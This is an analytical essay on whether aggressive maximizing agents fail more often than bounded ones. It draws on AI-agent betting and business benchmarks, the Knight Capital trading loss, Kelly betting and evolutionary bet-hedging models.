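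The agents knew the rule, and nearly all discussed it, but in nine runs they used no principled way of sizing bets, and in seven more they wrote code for the rule and never used it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version, repeatedly failed to call it, and then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 avoided ruin in all their runs. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the market and switched to penny bets for the rest of the season, as a sensible maximizer would.

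Experts from quantitative betting funds helped Grady and colleagues draw up a 52-point scale for the sophistication of each strategy. About 8% of runs that scored 11 to 18 points ended in ruin, compared with about 55% of runs that scored 0 to 5. This gap is partly built in, because the scale gives points for careful staking. Still, ruin was linked to poor strategy, and nothing suggests that the ruined agents aimed higher than the others.

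The ranking is less certain than the averages suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 34% in its best run and lost everything in its worst, on the same matches with the same instructions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly from each other, but both did significantly better than Kimi K2.5. Grady and colleagues point out that even those tests may overstate the differences, because every run used the same season. A season with different upsets might have favoured other strategies.

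### A company run by an agent

Doing nothing costs money in a simulated business, so an agent can't stay safe just by refusing to act. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave 16 models a fictional software company with $1 million in cash and no customers. For 500 simulated days, the agent set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with business clients. Its score was the cash left at the end, and the run ended in bankruptcy if cash fell below zero. Each model ran the company three times.

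Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. The table compares the three models that finished above $1 million in their best run with the three that never went bankrupt.

| Model | Bankruptcies in three runs | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 |
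| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $44,000 |

All the models that made money also went bankrupt at least once, and those that always survived lost most of what they started with. This seems to support the first premise, that aiming higher makes agents go bust more often, but it also suggests that the second, that the losses outweigh the gains, may be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol started with $1 million and ended with an average of about $3.8 million over its three runs, counting the bankrupt runs as zero, whereas Qwen 3.7 Max never ended with more than $365,000. An owner who could afford a few failures would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it usually goes bankrupt.

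But the other ten models don't fit this pattern. They went bankrupt in 21 of 30 runs, more often than the three that made money, and none of them ended a run above $1 million. Four of them failed every time, and Grok 4.20 lasted 36 days on average. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of early cash forecasts, the weak models' errors were much larger than those of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Caution didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly decided to spend less, wait and protect its cash, but it still went bankrupt once and had only $71,000 left in its best run. In this game, an agent could fail by growing recklessly, being too timid or not understanding its own accounts.

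With three runs per model, luck could easily explain all the differences between models. A model that goes bankrupt a third of the time has a 30% chance of surviving three runs. Ranking models by their best run also favors those whose results vary most, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average depends entirely on one good run. A simple program with fixed prices and a few spending rules beat every language model with the top score of $15.8 million, but the researchers had searched through many versions of those rules and reported the best one.

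### Live markets

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, had language models trade in live cryptocurrency markets in the autumn of 2025. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on rising or falling prices with borrowed money. According to *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model's only goal was to maximize its profit, but it was also shown its return per unit of risk as a check on reckless trading. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that each model started with $10,000 and that, when the first season closed on 3 November, Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek had $10,489. The other four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5, had between $4,126 and $5,799, which amounts to losses of 42% to 59%.

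None of them went bust, though a trader that loses half its capital in one season would struggle to survive another like it. The ranking is very weak evidence of the models' relative skill, because each had one account in one market, and six equally skilled traders using borrowed money would also finish far apart.

Two other trading tests show that more active trading doesn't always lead to larger losses. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), where models traded on the outcomes of real events, a Claude model made the most trades, 886, but its largest fall from a peak was 25.9%, compared with 30.8% for the two lowest-ranked models. The size of each position mattered more than the number of trades. In *StockBench* (2025), every model's largest fall was smaller than the 15.2% fall from buying and holding the same stocks, though the test covered only four months.

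### How far the games resemble real deployments

The gambling games, the football season and the software company all used imaginary money. A simulated company that fails has no creditors, and no owner steps in when its balance halves. The slot machine prompt also told the models they were in a casino, and they may have imitated gamblers from stories in their training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the investment game had no casino and 19% of its baseline games still ended in bankruptcy.

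The tests were also short. Dutta and Radner's profit maximizer can take more than a century to fail, which is too slow to show up in a test that lasts 500 days or one football season. A fixed end date also changes what is worth doing. GPT-5.6 Sol's company had no customers left by day 420 of its best run. This didn't hurt its score, because only the final cash counted, but a real owner would have been left with money in the bank and no working business.

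Newer models have since replaced the ones in all these tests. The six models in the gambling test were small or cheap even in 2025, and some of their mistakes, such as chasing losses in a game with known odds, may disappear as models get better at arithmetic and planning. But more capable models may still go bankrupt. In *CEO-Bench*, the two models with the highest scores did so in three of their six runs.

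## The Knight Capital loss of 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Group was a New Jersey trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares and, unlike the simulated companies in *CEO-Bench*, had real creditors. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The case is weaker evidence than it first appears for the first premise, that agents that push harder blow up more often, because the program that lost the money was not designed to make a profit and no longer had its rule for when to stop.

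The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on a software engineering blog, cautions that such an order compares a firm's conduct with the rules and doesn't explain the accident. So the order is a better guide to what the software did than to why Knight's staff acted as they did.

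### A retired function and a missed server

Other brokers sent Knight their customers' orders to buy and sell shares. Knight's router, a program called SMARS, split each of these "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. Its job was to fill the parent orders, and it had no profit target of its own.

Power Peg, a function in Knight's SMARS code, had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the function from sending child orders once the total reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code, because another application needed it, and nobody retested Power Peg afterwards. Before the move, Power Peg might have sent ten child orders of 100 shares for a 1,000-share order and then stopped, but after the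 move it would have kept sending child orders for as long as it ran.

This made no difference for seven years, because nothing called the function. Then the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) announced a program for small investors' orders, to start on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new SMARS code for the program, intending it to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" sent the order to the new program on servers with the new code, but still triggered Power Peg on any server with the old code.

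Knight began copying the new code onto its eight SMARS servers in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system responded to customer orders for pre-market trading by e-mailing a group of employees about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not usually read them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

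At 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but nothing passed that information to SMARS.

The faulty code turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, roughly 19,000 for each order and nearly 1,500 a second. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 stocks. They left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unintended holdings in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74, where it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million, which Popper (2012) put at about $10 million a minute. By October the cost had risen to $461.1 million, including $457.6 million of trading losses, according to WatersTechnology's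 *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*.

Knight's trades also moved prices for other traders, some of whom got better prices than they otherwise would have, while others got worse ones. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported that shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14.

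Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is a normal first response to a software failure, but here it restored the old code while orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so Power Peg started on those servers too. The fault now affected all incoming flagged orders, up from one in eight if orders were spread evenly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists automated rollback among the controls that Knight lacked. An automated rollback that restored the old code without resetting the flag would have made the same mistake faster.

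### The rule that was already in force

The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of loss in November 2010. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, for firms that can send orders directly to an exchange. Firms had to comply with most of it by 14 July 2011 and with the rest by 30 November 2011, so the whole rule had applied to Knight for eight months by the time of the loss.

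The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a firm to maintain controls "reasonably designed" to limit its financial exposure. It regulates which orders a firm may send, but not the purpose of its trading. The SEC found that Knight had failed to meet nearly every part of the rule.

| What the rule required | What Knight had on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|
| Automatic rejection of orders that would take the firm past a pre-set capital limit | No firm-wide limit connected to the sending of orders |
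| Rejection of erroneous or duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached SMARS, but no adequate ones on what left it |
| Controls for the other risks of market access | No written procedure for deploying SMARS code and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| A written description of the controls | An incomplete document, which omitted one trading desk until July 2012 |
| A review of the controls at least once a year | Reviews that never asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned |
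| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls complied | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The unwanted shares were piling up in an internal account called the 33 Account. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on this account's gross position (purchases and short sales added together), but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The final position was more than 3,000 times the limit. Had it grown evenly over the 45 minutes, it would have passed $2 million within a second. Even a firm-wide limit of $500 million would have stopped the trading in under four minutes, at a cost of perhaps $35 million if losses were proportional to the position. (The growth was probably slower at first, when only one server was faulty.)

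Senior staff saw the position growing, but their monitoring tool, PMON, displayed only trades that had already happened. It gave no automatic alarm, lagged on busy days, and didn't show the limits, so viewers had to know them by heart. A separate control limited the price of child orders to within 9.5% of the best quote, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders, which Knight had received before the opening.

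Knight had controls in place, and its compliance department had concluded before the July 2011 deadline that they satisfied the rule. That assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, so it was poorly suited to finding missing ones.

Limits that exist in the code but never run are also turning up in trading software built on language models. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) describes Webull MCP, a tool that connects AI agents to a brokerage account. Its code contains order size limits, but neither of the functions that check option orders calls them, so a single command can open a position with unlimited potential loss. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes something closer to a disabled bounded design in FinMem, an academic trading agent. The published code includes a risk-averse branch, but it is commented out, so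 it never runs. Both examples are flaws in code, and neither involves a loss like Knight's.

### The loss of October 2011

Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million to an automated mistake ten months earlier. In October 2011 it ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems with made-up data. When trading began on Monday, its lead market making desk was still using the test data to generate quotes, the prices at which it offers to buy and sell.

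Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a disaster recovery checklist. It didn't ask whether it could block erroneous orders from any of its systems, whatever the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight had reacted to earlier incidents "narrowly", with changes that would only prevent "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

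None of these changes would have helped in August 2012, when the fault was in a different program and occurred during market hours with real data. But the second change, which made the system stop after a trade, was a small step towards a bounded design. The SEC called it a control, though it has features of both a guardrail and a bounded design. SMARS needed the same kind of stopping rule, and had one until 2005.

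A $7.5 million loss was perhaps too small to prompt a wider review. At the rate Knight earned in the first half of 2012, it was about 6% of a year's pre-tax profit, while the August 2012 loss was almost four years' worth.

### Was the router an aggressive optimizer?

The router was not designed to maximize anything. Power Peg was supposed to fill an order and then stop, so it was a bounded design in the same sense as the target program in the first section, but its target was a number of shares instead of a daily profit. The mechanism for detecting that it had reached the target failed. The target program could fail in the same way if an error kept its profit reading at zero and it went on trading all day.

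The router's trades also made no sense for a profit seeker. *International Business Times' What follows should strike you as crazy* describes an early analysis by Nanex, a market data firm, which theorized that Knight's program was buying at the higher quoted price and almost immediately selling at the lower one, which would have lost a little on each trade. Nanex worked from market data before the SEC had published its findings, so its reading of the program is a guess. But a program that maximized profit and tracked its results would have had a reason to stop within minutes. The SEC's order notes that Knight automatically shuts down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceed their profit-and-loss limits. The order doesn't make clear whether Knight had these automatic shutdowns in August 2012, but if it did, at least some of its profit-seeking programs had better safeguards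 than the router.

The best case for counting Knight as evidence is that SMARS traded at high speed with large stakes, which makes it an aggressive agent whatever its objective. The SEC argued that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. Knight's loss averaged about $115 per execution. At that average, a rough calculation suggests that the same broken code, limited to ten trades a second, would have made 27,000 trades in 45 minutes and lost about $3 million, less than half of what Knight lost in October 2011.

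Kampik, Amaral and Hübner (2021), in *Developer Operations and Engineering Multi-Agent Systems*, also treat the router as an agent that failed. They suggest that one root cause was its "single-mindedness", because it kept issuing orders without reassessing whether they still served the purpose of the trading system. The runaway optimizer that people worry about is similar in this respect. But a program can be single-minded about any task, and the remedy they have in mind is better engineering and testing of agents, which doesn't require giving the agent more limited goals.

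The firm itself may also have been maximizing profit. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), the NYSE had designed its new program partly to take business away from Knight, so the firm had a strong reason to be ready on the first day. Doing without a second technician and leaving dead code in place for nine years also saved money, which raises profits in every year without an accident. A profit motive is plausible, but the SEC did not find that Knight had skipped checks to save money or meet the deadline, and carelessness would explain the same facts.

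Min and Borch (2022) offer a broader explanation that puts the risk in the market as a whole. Their paper, *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, draws on 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a trading firm. They argue that automated markets are prone to large accidents because their parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so one part's failure spreads quickly to others. On this view, the routers of modest firms are also at risk. Ambition may still be partly to blame, though, because firms pay for speed to make money, and speed leaves staff little time to step in.

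Even on the most favourable reading, Knight doesn't quite support the first premise, which is about how often agents blow up. Speed and size made this blowup far more expensive, but they didn't cause the missed server or the misplaced counter. We also can't estimate a rate from one firm without counting the equally fast routers that ran for years without trouble and the slower ones that failed. Knight is better evidence for the second premise, that the losses can outweigh the earnings, and almost no evidence that maximizing aims lead to blowups.

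### The rescue and the new owners

Knight Capital's *Form 10-Q* (2012) for the second quarter reports equity of $1.5 billion on 30 June, more than three times the loss. However, Knight had only $365 million in cash, and it depended on short-term funding that lenders could withdraw from one day to the next. In a filing quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight admits to "substantial doubt" about whether it could have stayed in business. It also claims that its brokerage subsidiaries met their net capital requirements (the liquid funds that a broker must hold) at all times, but the SEC later wrote of "significant net capital problems".

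In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm fails when its capital reaches zero. Knight nearly failed with about a billion dollars of equity left, because customers and lenders began to leave. A firm like this can fail with its capital well above zero, so a reserve that looks ample may be thin. Knight had already reduced its reserve by buying back shares. It had spent $855 million on the shares it still held, nearly twice the loss.

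Citadel, a hedge fund and competitor, offered Knight a $500 million loan on 5 August, which Knight turned down, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Instead, Knight Capital (2012) announced on 6 August, five days after the loss, that it had raised $400 million from a group including the investment bank Jefferies, the investment firm Blackstone, the broker TD Ameritrade and Getco, a rival electronic market maker. The investors received preferred shares that they could convert into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, for about 73% of the company. The stock fell to $3.11 that afternoon, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*, but the investors' stake was still worth about $830 million if converted.

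Such a share issue would normally have needed a shareholder vote, but Knight Capital used an NYSE exception for firms whose survival a delay would endanger, so the old shareholders lost most of the company without voting on it. Tom Joyce, the chief executive, stayed in his post and announced that Knight was "getting back to business as usual". Knight handed its duties as the designated market maker for 680 stocks to Getco and was to take them back a week later, according to The TRADE's *Knight to resume NYSE market making after software slip*.

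Customers took longer to return to some of Knight's services. Gandel (2012) reported in *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* that trading on Knight Match, a system popular with high-frequency traders, fell 44% from July to August. Knight lost $764.3 million in the third quarter, including a $143 million charge for the damage to its brand and competitive position. Joyce said the company would have made a small operating profit without the August loss and the write-downs that followed.

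WatersTechnology's *Knight Capital and Getco Complete Transformation to KCG* describes how Getco beat Virtu Financial, another electronic trading firm, in a contest to buy Knight. The merger was announced on 19 December 2012, and Knight and Getco combined into KCG Holdings on 1 July 2013. Virtu bought KCG on 20 July 2017 for $20 a share, about $1.4 billion, and made it a wholly owned subsidiary (Virtu Financial, 2017). Knight lost its independence, but its business passed to other automated trading firms. Virtu's chief executive promised to apply his company's technology, risk management and cost discipline to KCG's customer business, which suggests that Virtu planned to run the same business more efficiently.

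### What Knight changed and what the SEC required

Knight's response went further than in 2011. It hired IBM to review its software development, as IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* reported, and created the post of chief risk officer. A risk officer with authority over the whole firm can at least guard against problems that haven't happened yet. WatersTechnology's *Knight Capital Moves Ahead with C-Level Shakeup* adds that the head of operations and technology moved to another job and that Knight began looking for a new chief technology officer.

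Knight settled with the SEC in October 2013, in the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule. It paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the trading loss. The SEC also censured Knight and required it to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and deployed software, its order routers, its response to incidents, and whether its firm-wide capital limits automatically blocked orders. Knight had to adopt the consultant's recommendations or agree with the consultant on alternatives. The consultant would then certify the result and review it again within 180 days.

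These undertakings all concern controls, not the aim of the trading. The guardrail answer predicts this, but the support is weak for two reasons. The SEC was enforcing a rule about controls, so it had no reason to ask for anything else. The router's aim also didn't need replacing, because a router that fills an order and stops already does what its owner wants. A firm whose profit-seeking strategy blew up while working exactly as designed would be a better test of the fourth premise, since its owners would have to choose between limiting the strategy and giving it a different aim.

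## When the risk of ruin outweighs faster growth

Knight lost almost four years' worth of pre-tax profit in 45 minutes, but one loss can't establish the argument's second premise, that more aggressive agents lose more in blowups than they earn between them. Testing that requires comparing their gains in good years with how often they fail. The first section's comparison of trading programs did this by averaging profits over several years, and it assumed that the firm survives every blowup. If a loss can put the firm out of business, or shrink the capital that earns its next profit, the average is a poor guide. The numbers below illustrate this and are not estimates for real agents.

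### How much to stake on a good bet

Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet any part of its money on a coin flip that it wins 60% of the time. A win pays as much as the stake, so each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, and the agent maximizes its expected wealth by staking everything every time. After ten rounds it has, on average, 6.2 times its starting sum. But it has money left only if it won all ten bets, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. In those runs it ends with 1,024 times its starting sum, and in the rest it ends with nothing.

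In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly (1956) worked out a better stake than betting everything. He imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while he can still bet at the original odds. The wire sometimes transmits the wrong result. Staking everything maximizes the gambler's expected capital, but Kelly pointed out that he "would be broke with probability one if he continued indefinitely".

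Suppose instead that the gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of his capital each time. Every win multiplies his capital by 1 + f and every loss by 1 − f. Over many rounds, the share of wins settles at the probability of winning, q, so the growth rate per round settles at

G = q log(1 + f) + (1 − q) log(1 − f)

If a gambler repeatedly bets a fraction f of their capital at even odds, with probability q > 1/2 of winning each round, their capital's long-run growth rate is largest when f = 2q − 1. For q = 0.6, this stake, now known as the Kelly stake, is 20% of capital, and capital then grows by about 2% a round.

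Capital shrinks at a stake of 40%, even though every bet is favourable. After three wins and two losses, the 20% bettor has 1.2³ × 0.8² times the starting money, a gain of 10.6%, while the 40% bettor has 1.4³ × 0.6² times the starting money, a loss of 1.2%. The table shows the effect over 100 rounds. The typical result is the median, which here comes from 60 wins and 40 losses.

| Stake | Average wealth after 100 rounds | Typical wealth after 100 rounds |
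|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 times the start | 4.5 times the start |
| 20% | 51 times | 7.5 times |
| 40% | 2,200 times | 0.78 times |
| 100% | 83 million times | nothing |

The average result keeps rising as the stake increases to 100%, while the typical result peaks at a stake of 20%. If the 20% and 40% bettors bet on the same 100 coin tosses, the 20% bettor finishes with more money 87% of the time.

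Kelly noted that his rule doesn't always apply. If the game stops after a set number of bets, he wrote, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. He also described a gambler who should stake everything. The gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week and doesn't let him reinvest his winnings, so a loss this week doesn't affect next week's dollar. An automated agent is in the same position if its owner empties its account every evening and refills it every morning. The simple average in the first section is the correct test for such an agent as long as the owner can refill the account.

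The Kelly stake isn't especially safe either. In this game a bettor who follows it can't go broke, but has a 40% to 50% chance of losing at least half the starting wealth at some point. Knight nearly closed after losing less than a third of its equity, so a firm that depends on lenders and customers might not survive losses that large. With a 10% stake, the chance of losing half drops to about one in ten, and the bettor keeps three quarters of the growth. The Kelly rule also assumes that nobody can lose more than the stake, but a trader who borrows or a router that keeps sending orders can.

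### A maximizer that behaves cautiously

The Kelly bettor in this game stakes only 20% of its capital, but it still aims to maximize growth. The 20% follows from the odds, and if the chance of winning rose to 90%, the bettor would stake 80%. A program that always stakes 20% would do just as well at the original odds, so no one could tell the two apart from their results at those odds. A bounded design that stops for good once it has doubled its money would fall behind both, since the typical Kelly bettor's capital grows more than sevenfold in 100 rounds and keeps growing.

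So selection can remove reckless agents even if all the survivors are maximizers. The argument for bounded designs requires selection against maximizing, but in this game selection depends only on how much an agent stakes.

Blume and Easley reached a similar result for asset markets in 1992. The odds in a market aren't fixed, because prices depend on what the other traders do, but selection still favours the rule that gives a trader's share of total wealth the highest expected growth rate. If only one trader uses the best rule, that trader eventually owns everything, and prices settle as if nobody else were trading. The winning trader saves at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else and spreads those savings across possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. An expected-utility maximizer would do this if it had correct beliefs, enough patience and logarithmic utility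 from consumption. Rational traders with other preferences can lose out to traders whose rules are not rational.

Maximizing growth also depends on knowing the odds. An agent that thinks it wins 70% of its even-money bets, when it really wins 60%, will stake 40% of its capital under the Kelly rule and lose money over time. Badly calibrated growth maximizers could therefore disappear along with the reckless agents. People can also fail to apply the rule even when they know it, as Grady and colleagues' football bettors often did, though nearly all of them discussed it.

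The 1992 result does not carry over to every market. Blume and Easley later found that in complete markets, where traders can buy a claim on any future event, only patience and the accuracy of beliefs determine who survives, provided total resources are bounded. Attitudes to risk make no difference, so a timid trader and a bold one can both survive. In incomplete markets, even traders with accurate beliefs may not survive. Wrongly optimistic traders can bid prices up so far that well-informed traders choose to spend more now and save less, and then disappear.

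Some models also give overconfident traders higher expected returns because they take more risk. But Blume and Easley (2008) warn in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that "high expected returns say nothing about the possibility of survival". For example, staking everything at favorable odds maximizes a gambler's expected return, even though a single loss would ruin him.

### Growth rate against failure rate

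A market with many agents needs a different calculation, because designs spread by copying as well as by compounding their own money. Suppose aggressive agents spread at 30% a year and bounded agents at 20%, starting from equal numbers. Suppose also that bounded agents never fail, while each aggressive agent has a 5% chance a year of a failure that removes it, independently of the others. (All these rates compound continuously, like interest added at every moment.)

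The aggressive population then grows at 30 − 5 = 25% a year, still faster than the bounded one, and makes up 73% of the total after 20 years. At a failure rate of 12%, it grows at 18% a year and falls to 40% of the total in the same time. The two designs grow equally fast at a failure rate of 10%, which is the difference between their growth rates before failures. The second premise therefore holds if the aggressive design's extra failure rate exceeds its extra growth rate.

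Selection is slow when the two designs are closely matched. At a 12% failure rate, the aggressive design takes about 35 years to fall from half of all agents to a third. Over five or ten years, which is longer than most software stays in use unchanged, the shift would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Partial losses have to be more frequent than total losses to have the same effect. Suppose a blowup destroys 30% of an aggressive operator's capital, about the share of its equity that Knight lost. Measured by capital instead of number of agents, the aggressive group's 10-point lead in annual growth disappears if each operator has one such blowup every three years. If blowups come once every ten years, the group loses 3 points of growth a year and keeps 7 points of its lead.

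An agent's failure rate also depends on its reserves, because a larger reserve makes the same losses less likely to be fatal. Dutta (1991), in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization*, compared an agent that maximizes expected utility with one that cares only about survival. If the survival-seeker doesn't discount the future, it picks the option with the highest ratio of average return to variance at any level of wealth. Both agents' chances of failure approach zero as their starting wealth grows, but the survival-seeker's falls faster.

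The safe project in the section on Dutta and Radner's firm earns an average of 0.8 a year with variance 2, and the risky one earns 1 with variance 4 (money is in millions of dollars). An operator that starts with $4 million and never pays anything out has a 4% chance of ever going broke with the safe project and 14% with the risky one. With $12 million, the chances are 0.007% and 0.25%. The risky project is then 37 times as likely to ruin the operator, but the chance is still small, and the project earns a quarter more a year on average. A rich operator can therefore run an aggressive agent for a very long time, provided that it doesn't pay out its reserve under a barrier policy or raise its stakes as its wealth grows.

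### One flaw in every copy

The calculation above assumed that failures are independent, as when one agent's operator makes a bad trade and the others carry on. Copies of one program may fail together because they share code, and AI agents built on one model share its weaknesses. Knight's faulty function ended up running on all eight of its servers. A *common failure* strikes every copy of a design at once because they all share a flaw.

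Keep the growth rates of 30% and 20%, and let a single flaw wipe out all the aggressive agents together with a probability of 5% a year. Bounded agents don't have the flaw. The chance that the aggressive design lasts 20 years is then e⁻¹, or 37%. If it does last, it has had 20 years of growing ten points faster, and it outnumbers the bounded design by e² to 1, or 7.4 to 1. In the other 63% of cases, there are no aggressive agents left. (With growth and risk counted once a year instead of continuously, the figures are 36% and 5 to 1.)

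| Years | Chance that aggressive agents still exist | Aggressive agents per bounded agent, if they exist | Average over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 37% | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 8% | 148 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 22,000 | 148 |

The last column is the same as for independent failures at 5% a year, so on average the aggressive design comes out ahead in both situations, by a growing margin. An observer of any large market would see roughly this average if failures were independent, but hardly anyone would see it with common failure. The aggressive design's median life is 14 years, and after a century the average of 148 comes from fewer than one case in a hundred.

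In Chen and colleagues' test, the simulated software company run by GPT-5.6 Sol had a high average result but went bankrupt in two runs out of three. An investor who owns a hundred such companies gets something close to the average if they fail for unrelated reasons. If they all run on the same agent and it has a fatal flaw, they could all fail together and the investor could lose everything.

### What biologists learned from bad years

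Biologists met this problem when they studied populations in changing environments. Lewontin and Cohen (1969) showed in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* that the expected size of a population can grow without limit while the probability of extinction approaches one. Keiding (1974) explains in *Extinction and exponential growth in random environments* that extinction follows when the average *logarithm* of the offspring number is below zero, even if the average individual leaves more than one offspring.

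Suppose a population multiplies by 1.5 in a good year and by 0.6 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The average is 1.05, so expected size grows by 5% a year and reaches about 11 times the starting size after 50 years. But one good year and one bad year together multiply the population by 0.9, so after 25 of each, about 7% is left.

The economist Arthur Robson applied the idea to attitudes to risk in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (1996), where evolution selects individuals who are less averse to risks that strike them independently than to risks that strike everybody together. *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) explains why. Suppose each individual has x offspring with probability m(x). If the draws are independent and the population is large, it grows at the logarithm of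 the average, ln Σ m(x)x. If everybody gets the same draw, it grows at the average of the logarithm, Σ m(x) ln x, which is lower whenever x varies. If x can be zero for everybody at once, this second growth rate is minus infinity, so no growth advantage can make up for a common failure that spares nobody if the process goes on long enough.

Many real risks are partly shared. John Gillespie worked out the two extremes in the 1970s, and Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, joined them in one measure of long-run success:

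μ − ρη²/2 − (1 − ρ)η²/N

Here μ is the average number of offspring, η² its variance, N the population size and ρ the correlation between two individuals in the same generation. When ρ is zero, the penalty for variance is almost zero in a large population, because the variance is divided by N. When ρ is one, the penalty is the same at any population size. The formula is an approximation for modest variation around a mean near one, so it doesn't apply to total wipeouts.

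Schreiber's example has three types of organism that face wet or dry conditions with equal probability. A wet specialist has a relative offspring number of 1 in wet conditions and 0.6 in dry ones, for an average of 0.8. A dry specialist averages 0.775. A third, mixed type produces three quarters wet specialists and one quarter dry specialists, and averages 0.794. If each individual meets its own conditions independently, the wet specialist wins. If all individuals share the same conditions each year, the mixed type wins, with a score of 0.789 against 0.78. In a population of 500, the mixed type starts to win when the correlation between individuals' conditions passes about 0.4.

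When all individuals face the same weather, the mixed type does best, and it consists entirely of specialists. An operator could protect itself in the same way by running several unrelated aggressive designs. At the illustration's 5% yearly risk, two designs with unrelated flaws have a 60% chance that at least one lasts 20 years, and ten designs have a 99% chance. None of these designs needs a limit on its aim. Unrelated designs are hard to find, though, since trading programs may share a strategy and AI agents may share a model.

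Whether a shared risk favors caution also depends on its form. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, separate changes in birth and death rates from disasters that cut the population instantly. In their continuous-time model, shared changes in the rates have the same evolutionary effect as independent ones, and only disasters warrant extra caution. If every aggressive agent grows at 50% in one year and 10% in the next, the design ends up as numerous as it would under steady growth of 30%. Robson and Samuelson add that this doesn't contradict the earlier results. A population that alternates between two growth *rates* does as well as one that grows steadily at their average, but one that alternates between two growth *factors*, such as 1.5 and 0.6, does worse than their average suggests.

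A shared slump in profits therefore doesn't reduce an agent design's long-run share unless it closes operators or makes them drop the design. Suppose instead that a sudden common flaw strikes once every 20 years on average, as before, but spares some of the aggressive agents. In the typical case, the aggressive design still outgrows the bounded one unless each strike removes more than 86% of its copies. If a strike removes 80%, the survivors grow ten percentage points a year faster than the bounded design and make up the loss in about 16 years, which is less than the average gap between strikes. Some strikes will come sooner, but over a long period the gains outweigh the losses.

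### Re-entry and early lock-in

Frequent failures of an aggressive design favour bounded designs only if nobody restarts the aggressive one. Somebody may, especially if the flaw looks fixable. Blume and Easley attach a similar condition to Dutta and Radner's result that most surviving firms end up being non-maximizers. The result holds only if the firms that enter the market behave in sufficiently diverse ways.

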